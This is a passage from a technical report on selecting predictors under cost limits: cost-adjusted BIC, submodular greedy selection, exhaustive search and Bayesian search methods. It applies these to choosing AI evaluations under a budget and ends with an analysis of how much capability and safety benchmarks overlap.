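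No single cheap set stood out. The best had a posterior probability of only 15%, and eight others had more than 3%. The odds of the best set against the fourth-best were 2.2 to 1, which is too weak to decide between them, so a hospital could choose among the top sets on other grounds.

Fouskakis and colleagues report substantial agreement with the payoff-table method, because the two methods agree on whether 71 of the 83 indicators (85%) are important. But neither method marked 60 of those 71 as important. Of the 23 indicators that at least one method marked as important, both marked 11. When the search covered only the 14 indicators on the RAND scale, cost-adjusted BIC selected eight, which take 9 minutes in total, and the payoff table selected four, which take 5.5 minutes. Neither method selected the total APACHE II score.

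The two methods could easily have disagreed more. The payoffs came from experts' judgements about hospital audits, while the exchange rate in cost-adjusted BIC came from the number of patients and the price of the cheapest indicator. Larger payoffs could have changed the choice made with the payoff table, but not the choice made with cost-adjusted BIC.

### More data, weaker prices

Porter, Franck and Adams (2023) found in *Flexible cost-penalized Bayesian model selection* that the prices can stop mattering as the data grow. They simulated nine independent predictors, one for each combination of three prices (1, 3 and 9 minutes) and three strengths (none, smaller and larger). They measured accuracy with the C-statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

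With 150 cases, benefit-only selection chose five predictors that took 25 minutes in total, with a C-statistic of 0.84. The cost-adjusted prior chose two that took 4 minutes, with a C-statistic of 0.78. After Porter and colleagues added 450 cases from the same source, both methods chose all six predictors that had any effect. This set took 26 minutes, more than six times as long as the set the cost-adjusted prior had chosen with 150 cases.

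This happens because quadrupling the number of cases roughly quadruples the fall in deviance from any predictor with a real effect, but raises log n by only 28%, from 5.0 to 6.4. In the RAND data, an indicator that takes half a minute must lower the deviance by 0.0031 per patient. With ten times as many patients, the required reduction would be only 0.0004 per patient, although staff time would cost the same and a better forecast would be worth no more. In Kadane and Dickey's version of Lindley's rule, the required improvement per patient stays constant as the number of patients grows.

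Statisticians normally count this behaviour as a strength of BIC. It makes the score consistent, meaning that with enough data it selects exactly the predictors that have an effect. Miyawaki and MacEachern question whether consistency is the right goal when predictors cost money, since a slightly inferior model may be more useful in practice. Their doubt seems justified when the task is choosing what to buy.

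Prices still mattered with RAND's 2,532 patients. Porter and colleagues suggest that correlated predictors, or the large number of candidates, might explain such cases. Correlation is a plausible explanation here, because a hospital that drops the coma score can use the confusion record instead. The predictors in the simulation were independent, so they had no substitutes.

### Turning the penalty up or down

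Porter and colleagues' remedy is to raise each price ratio to a power b that the user chooses:

score(S) = deviance(S) + log n × (sum of (c_j/c₀)ᵇ over the predictors in S)

When b = 0, every ratio becomes 1, which gives benefit-only selection. When b = 1, the score is cost-adjusted BIC. The cheapest predictors count as one predictor each at any b, while a predictor at nine times their price counts as three when b is 0.5 and as 81 when b is 2.

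Instead of settling on one value of b, users can calculate every predictor's inclusion probability for a range of values and plot the results as curves, which Porter and colleagues call inclusion paths. In simulated data with 450 cases, the inclusion probability of the expensive predictor with the smaller effect fell below 0.5 at b = 1, and that of the expensive predictor with the larger effect at b = 1.1. The two mid-priced predictors followed at 1.5 and 1.8. In another simulation, a cheap and an expensive predictor had a correlation of 0.7. Benefit-only selection preferred the expensive one, but as b rose, its inclusion probability fell towards 0 and that of the cheap one rose to 1.

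Changing b also changes how prices add up. At b = 0.5, one test at 100 times the lowest price counts as 10 predictors, but two tests at 50 times the lowest price count as about 14, though the total price is the same. A low b therefore favours a few expensive tests over many moderately priced ones. Porter and colleagues' supplement offers a linear alternative, 1 + b(c_j/c₀ − 1), which avoids this problem for sets with the same number of tests. It is a weighted average of the ordinary BIC penalty and the cost-adjusted one.

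Porter and colleagues' main example uses the records of 297 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, some of whom had heart disease. The 13 candidate predictors cost between $1 and $102.90 in Canadian dollars. For each value of b, they chose the predictors with an inclusion probability of at least 0.5.

With benefit-only selection, the regression used seven predictors, which cost $381.40 per patient, and had a C-statistic of 0.934. At b = 1, only the four $1 predictors remained: age, sex, type of chest pain and resting blood pressure. The price fell to $4 and the C-statistic to 0.849. (Porter and colleagues put $4 at 2.3% of the larger price, but it is about 1%.) When Porter and colleagues tested the regressions on patients left out of the fitting, the C-statistics were 0.914 with seven predictors and 0.833 with four.

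A C-statistic of 0.849 for $4 might be useful for deciding which patients to examine further, but a hospital would probably not base a diagnosis on it. Intermediate values of b gave better compromises. The C-statistic was 0.931 at b = 0.15, almost the same as with no price penalty, and fell to 0.917 at b = 0.25 and 0.887 at b = 0.35. Porter and colleagues also describe a hospital with a limit of $200 per patient, which could use the four cheap predictors and two of the expensive tests for $192.20.

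### A ceiling on the price of a test

At b = 1, the method could not have chosen the expensive tests, whatever the results from the heart patients. A regression with no predictors can always give every case a probability of one half, for a deviance of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, per case. Deviance cannot fall below zero, so predictors can lower it by at most 2n log 2 across n cases. A test with a larger penalty than that will score worse than using no tests, even if it predicts perfectly.

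Suppose an auditor had test results for 50 past AI models and knew which of them had gone on to cause harm. This is a generous assumption, given how few frontier models there are. The deviance could fall by at most 2 × 50 × log 2 = 69.3, and each unit of price ratio would add log 50 = 3.91 to the penalty. Dividing the first number by the second gives 17.7, so the auditor could never choose a test that costs more than about 18 times as much as the cheapest on the list.

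| Data | Cases | Largest possible fall in deviance | Penalty per unit of price ratio | Highest ratio that could be chosen | Highest ratio on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND pneumonia patients | 2,532 | 3,510 | 7.84 | 448 | 20 |
| Cleveland heart patients | 297 | 412 | 5.69 | 72 | 103 |
| Past AI models (invented) | 50 | 69.3 | 3.91 | 18 | 10,000 |

The hospital indicators were all far below their ceiling, so the data could determine which ones were selected. Six of the 13 heart predictors cost $87.30 or more, which put them above the ceiling for the heart data. The $4 regression at b = 1 is therefore weak evidence of how useful those six tests are.

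The ceiling of 18 assumes that half of the 50 AI models caused harm. If only five did, a forecast with no predictors would have a deviance of 32.5, and the highest possible ratio would be about 8. If only one did, the highest ratio would be 2.5. If none did, the deviance with no predictors would be zero, and the method would not choose any test, however cheap.

Real evaluation prices go well beyond these limits. Suppose an auditor pays the top prices in Hugging Face's figures, and the cheapest test on the list is TAU-bench Airline, at $180. SWE-bench Verified Mini then costs roughly 9 times as much, GAIA 16 times, MLE-bench 31 times and PaperBench 53 times. With 50 past models, the auditor could not choose MLE-bench or PaperBench, however informative their results were.

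The result also depends on tests that the auditor may never use. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific tasks, costs up to $77. Adding it to the list lowers c₀ from $180 to $77, which raises the ratio to 21 for SWE-bench and 37 for GAIA. Neither can then be chosen, even though neither has become more expensive or less informative. The ceiling applies to the total price of a set as well as to each test in it, so if the list included a $1 quiz, the method would never select a set costing more than $17.72. The formula divides by the lowest price, so it would not work if any test were free.

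A lower b raises the ceiling. For a $10,000 test beside a $1 test, 10,000ᵇ must be below 17.7, so b must be below about 0.31. With b just under that limit, the $10,000 test would still have to forecast almost perfectly. If it lowered the deviance by 20, a large improvement with 50 cases, b would have to be below about 0.18. A test that costs 10,000 times as much would then count as only about five times as expensive, and prices would have little influence on the choice.

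Porter and colleagues leave the choice of b to the user. They suggest looking for a set that fits the budget and predicts well enough, and they list an upper bound for b as future research. The ceiling gives such a bound for yes-or-no outcomes, but it only rules out values above it. To choose among the rest, the auditor must decide how much accuracy is worth, which is the judgement that cost-adjusted BIC was meant to avoid.

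### Does a price belong in a prior?

A prior is meant to express belief. The price of a measurement is poor evidence about whether it forecasts the outcome, and expensive tests may well be more informative, since people keep paying for them. Yet with 2,532 patients, the cost-adjusted prior gives the total APACHE II score odds of about 5 in 10³³ of belonging in the regression, which no doctor would believe. Porter and colleagues accept this objection, and they call their results "cost-adjusted" probabilities and warn against reading them as the chance that a model is true.

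The objection matters mainly when someone uses the probabilities themselves, for example to average the forecasts of several regressions. Someone who only wants the set with the best score can mostly ignore it, because the price term is the same number whether one calls it part of the prior or part of the loss.

Suppose an auditor has already run a $1 quiz and a $3 test on a new AI model. A regression based on the quiz puts the chance of harm at 2%, and one based on the test puts it at 40%. Data on 50 past models favour the second regression by a Bayes factor of 50, so with equal prior odds, the averaged forecast is 39%. The cost-adjusted prior gives the second regression odds of 1 to 50 because its test costs three times as much. This exactly cancels the evidence and lowers the forecast to 21%, even though the auditor has already paid for both tests and their prices have no bearing on how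 dangerous the model is.

Fouskakis and colleagues defend the method on practical grounds, because stakeholders don't have to agree on a set of payoffs. This saves a lot of work, but the method still puts a value on accuracy. That value comes from log n and the cheapest price rather than from anyone with a stake in the result, which makes it harder to notice and to dispute. Stakeholders may also disagree about the prices. Porter and colleagues point out that a patient might base a test's price on its discomfort or risk, while a hospital would use the fee.

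The alternative is to keep beliefs and preferences in separate steps. In *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models*, Hahn and Carvalho first fit a regression to all the predictors, using whatever prior suits the problem. They then look for a smaller regression whose forecasts stay close to those of the full one, by minimising

λ × (number of predictors kept) + (average squared gap between the two sets of forecasts)

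The constant λ is the amount of accuracy the user would give up to remove one predictor. Hahn and Carvalho call priors "an unnatural vehicle" for a preference for short models. That remark concerns models that are easy to understand, but they introduce the formula itself in terms of the cost of collecting data. Replacing the number of predictors with their total price would turn the formula into a version of Lindley's rule, with λ as the exchange rate between accuracy and money.

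Their examples also show why an inclusion probability is a poor guide to a predictor's value. In the diabetes data that Miyawaki and MacEachern also used, sex had an inclusion probability of 0.98, but removing it from a five-predictor regression lowered R-squared only from 50.8% to 49.2%. The data left almost no doubt that sex had an effect, but the effect was small. Closely correlated predictors, by contrast, share the inclusion probability among themselves, so each can look unimportant even if the forecast needs one of them. An auditor who followed inclusion paths could therefore drop two overlapping tests when one should have been kept.

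Separating the steps can also make the choice less sensitive to the prior. On a crime dataset with 15 predictors and 47 places, Hahn and Carvalho's method selected the same seven predictors under three different priors. Keeping every predictor with an inclusion probability above 0.5 gave 11 under one prior and seven under another.

The same approach works for yes-or-no outcomes if the log-likelihood replaces squared error. In data on 1,000 loan applicants, about 35 of 48 predictors forecast creditworthiness nearly as well as the full set. Hahn and Carvalho note that whether to drop the remaining predictors depends on how much those predictors cost to measure. *Bayesian Quantile Regression with Subset Selection* (2023) extends the approach from averages to quantiles, such as the level that only one case in twenty exceeds. This could suit an auditor who cares more about unusually bad outcomes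 than typical ones.

With price in the loss, there is no ceiling that depends on the cheapest test, and adding a $1 quiz to the list does not change the value of the others. Learning from 50 past models is still difficult, but the difficulty appears as wide uncertainty about how well each test forecasts harm, as it should. To pick a single regression, Hahn and Carvalho suggest taking the smallest one whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of the full regression. This would work badly with so few cases, because almost any two regressions would be indistinguishable and the auditor would buy very little simply for lack of data.

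Their plots are more useful, because they show how much accuracy is lost, and how uncertain that loss is, as the regression uses fewer variables. If the horizontal axis showed total price, an auditor with a fixed budget could read off roughly how much accuracy that budget would buy, without having to put a value on accuracy.

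## How should a fixed budget be spent when predictors overlap?

An auditor with a fixed budget can use cost-limited selection, which means looking for the most accurate set of tests that the budget covers. How much a test adds depends on the other tests in the set. A test that overlaps with others adds less than its accuracy on its own would suggest, and some tests add far more. Ranking the tests by individual worth per dollar and buying from the top may therefore not produce the best set.

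### Four tests and a budget of 110

Suppose an auditor has 110 to spend and can choose among three tests:

| Test | Price | Correlation with the outcome | R-squared alone | R-squared per 100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| B | 50 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| C | 40 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

A and B have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and C is uncorrelated with both. An auditor who chooses by the last column buys B and then A, which uses the full budget of 110 and explains 37.9% of the variation in the outcome. A costs 60 but adds only 1.9 percentage points to what B explains. Buying B and C instead would cost 90 and explain 52%.

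Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, give the formula for any number of predictors: R² = bᵀM⁻¹b, where b lists their correlations with the outcome and M is the table of their correlations with one another. For two predictors, the gain from adding the second to the first works out as

gain = (r₂ − r₁r)² / (1 − r²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two predictors' correlations with the outcome, and r is their correlation with each other. The product r₁r is the correlation the second predictor would have with the outcome if it added no information to the first. When A is added to B, this product is 0.54. A's actual correlation with the outcome is 0.6, so the gain is 0.06²/0.19, or 0.019.

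By the same formula, a predictor that looks worthless on its own can also produce a large gain. Let D be a test that is uncorrelated with the outcome but has a correlation of 0.6 with A. Adding D to A raises R-squared from 0.36 to 0.56.

Statisticians call D a suppressor. A's score partly reflects something irrelevant to the outcome, and D measures that part, so the auditor can subtract it. With all scores on a common scale, the best forecast is 0.94 × A − 0.56 × D. An auditor who judged D only by its own correlation with harm would not buy it. In an audit, D might measure general capability, because a more capable model may score higher on a safety benchmark just by being better at exam questions, whether or not it behaves more safely after release.

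A high correlation between two tests also doesn't prove that one of them is redundant. If B's correlation with the outcome were 0.3 instead of 0.6, and its correlation with A were still 0.9, the two tests together would explain 66% of the variance in the outcome, which is more than the sum of the 36% and 9% they explain separately. A rule such as "drop any test that correlates above 0.9 with another" could therefore discard a useful test.

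However, estimating these large gains requires accurate correlations. When r is 0.9, the formula divides by only 0.19, which magnifies errors in the correlations. If chance raised B's measured correlation with the outcome from 0.6 to 0.7, the apparent gain from adding B to A would jump from 0.019 to 0.135. An error of that size would not be surprising with data from 50 past models.

### Diminishing returns

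A measure of accuracy F is submodular if a test never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. In symbols, for any set S contained in a larger set T, and any test x outside T,

F(S with x) − F(S) ≥ F(T with x) − F(T)

R-squared is submodular for A, B and C. It is no longer submodular when D is included, because D adds nothing on its own but adds 0.20 to a set containing A.

If accuracy is submodular, a simple shortcut works fairly well. In greedy selection, the auditor starts with no tests and repeatedly adds the one with the largest gain given those already chosen. To choose five tests out of 20 this way, the auditor compares 90 sets instead of 15,504. In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved how far the result can fall short. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, set out the conditions.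 Accuracy must be submodular, it must be zero with no tests, extra tests must never lower it, and every test must cost the same. Greedy selection of L tests then achieves at least a fraction

1 − (1 − 1/L)ᴸ

of the accuracy of the best possible L tests. The fraction is 75% for two tests and 67% for five, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The proof uses the gap between the auditor's accuracy and the best possible accuracy. At any stage, adding all L tests in the best set would close this gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of these tests separately sum to at least the whole gap, so at least one test must close at least 1/L of it. Greedy selection picks a test at least as good as that one, so each purchase leaves at most 1 − 1/L of the previous gap.

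Krause and Guestrin applied this to information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about a target after seeing the results. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty. Information gain is not always submodular. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the target is whether they land differently. The first coin an auditor sees gives zero bits of information about the target, and the second gives one bit, which settles it. A greedy auditor would therefore see no reason to look at either coin.

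Information gain is provably submodular if the test results are independent of one another once the hidden quantities are known. Thermometers in different rooms might satisfy this condition if each has its own random error. Two AI evaluations graded by the same language model probably would not, because they share the grader's mistakes.

Whether the theorem applies also depends on what the auditor wants to learn. Suppose A depends on both how dangerous and how capable a model is, D depends only on capability, and each has its own error. The theorem applies if the auditor wants to learn about both danger and capability. If the auditor wants to forecast only danger, this is the suppressor case again, where D is useless alone but improves the forecast when used with A.

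Krause and Guestrin also compared their method with a popular way of avoiding redundancy, repeatedly choosing the measurement that is hardest to predict from those already chosen. In a laboratory with many temperature sensors, five sensors chosen for information gain predicted the temperature of each area better than as many as 20 chosen for unpredictability. On highway data from 77 traffic detectors, those chosen for unpredictability provided slightly less information than detectors picked at random. Auditors who seek variety for its own sake therefore risk choosing useless tests, since a test with purely random results would not overlap with any other.

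A theorem about information may not apply to decisions. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that the value of information is not submodular in general, because several results may be needed before a decision changes.

### When tests have different prices

When tests have different prices, the natural greedy rule is to pick the test with the largest gain per dollar. On its own, this rule doesn't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible gain. Suppose the budget is $100, a $1 quiz explains 2% of the variation, and a $100 red-teaming exercise explains 90%. The quiz has the higher gain per dollar, so the auditor buys it first and can no longer afford the exercise.

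Sviridenko (2004) restored the 63% guarantee in *A note on maximizing a submodular set function subject to a knapsack constraint*. The auditor starts from every affordable set of three tests and adds tests to each greedily by gain per dollar until no more fit the budget. The auditor also checks every affordable set of one or two tests, then keeps the best set found. The guarantee still requires that accuracy be submodular and never fall as tests are added, and that the price of a set be the sum of its tests' prices.

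For n candidate tests, this requires roughly n⁵ evaluations of accuracy. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) shows that starting from pairs is enough. A much quicker repair is to take the better of the greedy set and the best single test, but the same paper finds that this can yield as little as 43% of the optimum. Krause and Guestrin mention a quick algorithm of their own with a guarantee of about 32%. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in general, even with equal prices, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

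All these results assume that the accuracy of each set is known. Krause and Guestrin show that if each estimated gain may be off by up to ε, the accuracy guaranteed for L equally priced tests falls by 2Lε. With five tests and errors of up to 0.05 in R-squared, the guarantee falls by 0.5, or 50 percentage points. If the best five tests would explain 60% of the variance, the guarantee without errors would be about 40%, so errors of this size would leave no guaranteed accuracy.

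Krause and Guestrin's errors came from approximate calculation on a known statistical model, so more computing would shrink them, whereas an auditor's errors would come mainly from having data on few past AI models. Greedy selection might still do well, but the theorem would no longer be a reason to expect it.

### When R-squared is only roughly submodular

Suppressors rule out the 63% guarantee for R-squared, but Das and Kempe found a weaker one that degrades gradually. For any group of tests that the auditor might add to a set, they compare the gains from adding each test separately with the gain from adding the whole group:

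γ = smallest value of (sum of separate gains) / (gain from the whole group)

γ is the smallest value of this ratio across all groups of up to k tests, added to any subset of the tests that greedy selection chose. If R-squared is submodular, γ is at least 1. For tests A and D, starting from no tests, the ratio is 0.36/0.56, or 0.64.

Das and Kempe prove that greedy selection of k equally priced tests achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible R-squared. The fraction is 63% when γ is 1, 47% when it is 0.64 and 33% when it is 0.4.

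Redundancy does not weaken this guarantee, because only groups of predictors that are worth more together than separately lower γ. The separate gains of A and B add up to 0.72 and their joint gain is 0.38, so the ratio of separate to joint gains is well above 1. Earlier guarantees weakened as predictors became more correlated, even if the correlation was harmless redundancy.

Greedy selection did much better in practice than its guaranteed minimum. Das and Kempe tested it on simulated data and used it to predict house prices in Boston from 15 features and life expectancy in 65 countries from 29 development indicators. They selected two to eight predictors each time and found the true optimum by exhaustive search. Greedy selection was optimal or nearly so on all three data sets, even though γ was usually below 0.4 on the real ones. Ranking predictors by their separate correlations, as in the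 purchase of B and A, did worst.

The life-expectancy data are closest in size to what an AI auditor might have, but they were an easy case because the adolescent birth rate alone was a very strong predictor. Das and Kempe also treated the measured correlations as exact and didn't test the chosen sets on new cases. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that greedy selection finds sets that fit the data, but not that those sets would forecast well.

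### Checking every set

An auditor with a few dozen tests may not need an approximation algorithm. Twenty tests form about a million sets, while Sviridenko's algorithm takes roughly n⁵ evaluations, which is 3.2 million for 20 tests. Checking every set takes fewer evaluations for up to about 22 tests. It also finds the best set, whereas the algorithm only guarantees one at least 63% as good, and it works whether or not accuracy is submodular.

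When the list of tests is longer, a tight budget can keep the number of possible sets small enough to check them all. If the auditor can afford at most eight of 30 tests, there are at most 8.7 million sets. With 40 tests there are about 100 million, which a computer scoring 100,000 sets a second would finish in about 17 minutes. Scoring a set from a table of correlations can easily be that fast, but repeated cross-validation would be much slower.

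Exhaustive search also works with separate limits on dollars, days and queries, because it can skip any set that exceeds one. Gain per dollar is less helpful when time is the scarcest resource.

Integer programming can often reach the same answer with less work. The auditor gives each test a variable that is 1 if they buy it and 0 if they don't, and writes the constraints as inequalities. Solvers typically use a method called branch and bound. They split the possible sets into those with a given test and those without it, calculate an upper limit on the accuracy in each branch, and discard a branch if its limit is below the accuracy of the best set found so far. For R-squared, a valid upper limit is the R-squared of all the tests not excluded from the branch, since removing predictors cannot improve the fit to the same data. Krause and Guestrin caution that branch-and-bound methods offer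 no guarantee about running time, and they consider typical practical problems too large for exact algorithms. However, their examples involved dozens of sensors or more, and many audits would have fewer tests to choose from.

The four tests here form only 16 possible sets. Suppose D costs 40, has a correlation of 0.3 with B, and is uncorrelated with C. The table compares the best set at each budget with the set chosen by greedy selection on gain per unit of price.

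| Budget | Best set | Variation explained | Greedy set | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | B | 36% | B | 36% |
| 90 | B, C | 52% | B, C | 52% |
| 110 | A, D | 56% | B, C | 52% |
| 140 | A, C, D | 72% | B, C, D | 56% |
| 190 | A, B, C, D | 78% | A, B, C, D | 78% |

Greedy selection goes wrong at budgets of 110 and 140 because it starts with B, which is slightly cheaper than A but combines less well with D. The auditor cannot see this at the first step, when D still looks worthless.

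The table would also help whoever sets the budget, because calculating the best set for a range of budgets shows what extra money would add. Raising the budget from 110 to 140 adds 16 percentage points, whereas the next 50 adds only six. A funder who refuses the extra 30 has in effect decided that 16 points aren't worth that much.

When the correlations are uncertain, the top set out of a million may rank first by luck. An auditor would do better to look at all the sets that score nearly as well and prefer one that still scores well when any single past model is left out of the data.

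### Searching when a ceiling blocks the way

The RAND pneumonia data have 83 candidate indicators, far too many to test every combination. In *Population-based reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo methods for Bayesian variable selection*, Fouskakis, Ntzoufras and Draper (2009) looked for the sickness scale that best predicted death within a fixed data-collection budget.

The standard search method for such a problem is reversible-jump Markov chain Monte Carlo (RJMCMC), the random walk that the same researchers used with cost-adjusted BIC. *Reversible jump MCMC* (Green and Hastie, 2009) describes its use for problems where the number of unknowns is itself unknown. Variable selection is one such problem because we don't know beforehand how many predictors belong in the regression.

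A cost limit can trap the walk in one group of good sets. Without a limit, the walk can often move from one good set to another by adding a new predictor before dropping an old one. With a limit, the larger set in between may cost too much, so the walk has to drop a useful predictor first. Fouskakis and colleagues found that the standard algorithm often fails because the good sets form several separate groups and the limit blocks the paths between them.

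In the four-test example, any set of three tests exceeds the budget of 110. A walk that adds or drops one test at a time must therefore pass through a single test to get from B and C to A and D, and no single test explains more than 36%. With 50 cases and ordinary BIC, the posterior odds of B and C against B alone are about 190 to 1, so the walk would occasionally cross. With 2,532 cases, the odds would exceed 10¹⁵⁰ to 1, and the walk would in practice never leave B and C.

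Letting the walk swap one test for another would solve this small example. With 83 indicators, however, a good alternative may differ from the current selection in many indicators, for example by replacing one that takes ten minutes with half a dozen quick ones.

Fouskakis and colleagues' solution combines a population of walks with simulated tempering. Tempering flattens the score so that poor sets are only slightly less probable than good ones, which lets a walk easily cross the gaps between good sets. Exchanges within the population then let the search of the true score reach good sets that single steps could not have reached.

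Compared with standard RJMCMC, the population version moved more efficiently between distant groups of good sets, converged sooner, and gave more precise estimates for the same computing time. It selected the scale with the highest posterior probability, which contained exactly the indicators with inclusion probabilities of at least one half. Fouskakis and colleagues judged this scale medically sensible and a good predictor of death. These results support the search method, but they do not show that a cost ceiling leads to better choices than a payoff table.

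An auditor choosing among 20 tests would not need a random search. One might be worthwhile, though, if each test comes in several versions with different scaffolds or numbers of repeats, because the number of options grows quickly. With four versions of each test, and at most one version of any test selected, there are about 95 trillion possible selections.

Miyawaki and MacEachern mention that lists of more than about fifty predictors can be handled more simply by removing the weak ones first. This is safe only if predictors are judged in combination with one another, because screening each one by its own correlation with the outcome would remove D.

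### Tests that share a price

The greedy guarantees also require the price of a set to be the sum of its members' prices. Miyawaki and MacEachern's diabetes example violates this because a single fee covers both blood measures. Dropping only one measure would have saved no money, which explains why the two left the best set together. Miyawaki and MacEachern point out that the same fee can be expensive for a person who thinks their risk of diabetes is low and cheap for one who thinks it is high.

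An agent test harness, the software that runs a model on tasks and records the results, can create the same kind of shared cost. Suppose a harness costs 30 to set up, and each of three test suites then costs 10 to run. The first suite costs 40, and the other two cost 10 each. Each suite explains 12% of the variation in the outcome. A separate red-teaming exercise costs 50 and explains 20%, and there is no overlap in what the four explain.

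With a budget of 60, greedy selection by gain per unit of price starts with red-teaming, because 20% for 50 is a better ratio than 12% for 40. The auditor then has 10 left, which is not enough for the harness, so the total explained stays at 20%. Buying the harness and all three suites would have cost 60 and explained 36%.

Auditors can deal with this by solving the problem twice. The first version excludes the harness and its suites. The second subtracts 30 from the budget for the harness and lists each of its suites at 10. Prices add up normally within each version, and the auditors take the better result. Three shared facilities would require eight versions, which is still manageable. An exhaustive search doesn't need this adjustment because it can use the actual price of every set.

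Some predictors may be free. In their ozone example, Miyawaki and MacEachern treated five of the ten predictors as free because weather reports usually include them, and assigned a cost only to the other five. As that cost rose, the best set lost its two measures of the height of a warm layer of air. An AI auditor who trusts the developer's own test results might similarly treat them as free and spend the budget on whatever adds most to them.

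Sharing a harness can also make tests more redundant. If the harness fails to bring out a model's full capabilities, the scores on all three suites will probably be too low, and running more suites with the same harness will not correct the error. The three suites might then explain much less than 36% between them, and a separate red-teaming exercise could be the better purchase even though the bundle looks cheaper.

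## How much do AI evaluations overlap?

AI models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on most others, and the correlation between two of these benchmarks is typically about 0.7. Safety tests overlap less predictably. Scores on some mostly reflect how capable a model is, while scores on others with the same label are barely correlated with each other.

### What ten overlapping tests are worth

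Suppose k tests all have the same correlation r with one another and an auditor averages their scores. If each score has a variance of 1, the average has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. An average of n independent tests would have a variance of 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of tests:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten tests with a correlation of r = 0.7 are therefore equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent tests. The effective number cannot rise above 1/r, so even a hundred such tests would be equivalent to only about 1.4.

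The effective number of independent tests, n, also determines how well the tests forecast an outcome. If every test has the same correlation with the outcome, the R-squared of the whole set is n times the R-squared of one test. With a correlation of 0.3, one test explains 9% of the variation. Ten independent tests would explain 90%, but ten tests with a correlation of 0.7 among themselves would explain only about 12%.

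The formula assumes that the tests are interchangeable, so it would undervalue a suppressor. It also doesn't account for why the tests overlap. If they all measure the same ability, their average will measure that ability well, but if they overlap because the same flawed grader marked them all, the average will also contain the grader's errors.

### One general factor

The first component in a principal component analysis is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across models. Its share of the total variation is a convenient measure of overlap. If all the correlations between tests are equal and positive, this share is exactly 1/n, so a share of 70% corresponds to about 1.4 tests.

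In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this analysis to construct a general capability score for chat models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) describes how Ruan and colleagues (2024) similarly reduced benchmark scores to a few components and used those to predict how models would perform on new tasks.

Newer models show the same pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that every pair of benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also report one dominant factor. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found one among alignment tests of 37 behaviours, such as honesty and accepting shutdown.

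| Study | Models | Tests | Share of first component or factor | Effective number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 capability benchmarks | 71% | 1.4 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 capability benchmarks | 75% | 1.3 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 capability benchmarks | 79% | 1.3 |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 capability benchmarks | 90% | 1.1 |
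| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 alignment behaviours | 60% | 1.7 |

The last column is 1 divided by the share, so it is approximate where the correlations differ. The rows are not fully independent evidence, because two of them use scores from the same leaderboard, Artificial Analysis.

Researchers disagree about how many further factors there are. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variation and keeps two more. Zhu's rule for separating real factors from chance kept only one. But when Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from the other eleven, three factors gave an R-squared of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the plain average of the eleven. Those results came from linear methods, which fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, the average predicted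 better than the three factors. A single capability score therefore captures most of what these benchmarks measure, but probably not all of it.

### Large and small models in one sample

These correlations depend on which models the researchers include. The sample in *Safetywashing* ranged from a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to models more than a hundred times larger. Almost any test will separate models that differ this much, so almost any two tests will rank them in a similar order. An auditor, however, is more likely to compare a new frontier model with its close competitors.

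Suppose each test score is the sum of general ability and a part specific to that test. Across models of all sizes, general ability has a variance of 7 and each specific part has a variance of 3, so two tests have a correlation of 0.7. Among the newest models, the standard deviation of general ability might be a third as large, which cuts its variance to 7/9. If the specific parts vary as much as before, the correlation falls to 0.21, and ten tests are worth 3.5 independent ones instead of 1.4.

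Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for model size, and that the components used by Ruan and colleagues have the same problem. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size from Open LLM Leaderboard data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Ten tests would then be equivalent to 1.9 independent tests instead of 1.5.

Developers often don't publish the size of frontier models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. After this adjustment, the first factor explained 59.6% of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%. The 95% interval for this drop is wide, from −5 to 33 percentage points. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per reasoning setting, the drop was 24 points.

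Auditors choosing tests to tell this year's models apart should make this adjustment, because they will overestimate how redundant the tests are if they don't remove the trend. They need to keep the trend if they want to know whether this year's models are more dangerous than last year's.

### What is left of safety tests

Ren and colleagues compared their capability score with scores on safety benchmarks, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. Their correlations are based on rankings of the models:

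| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
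| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
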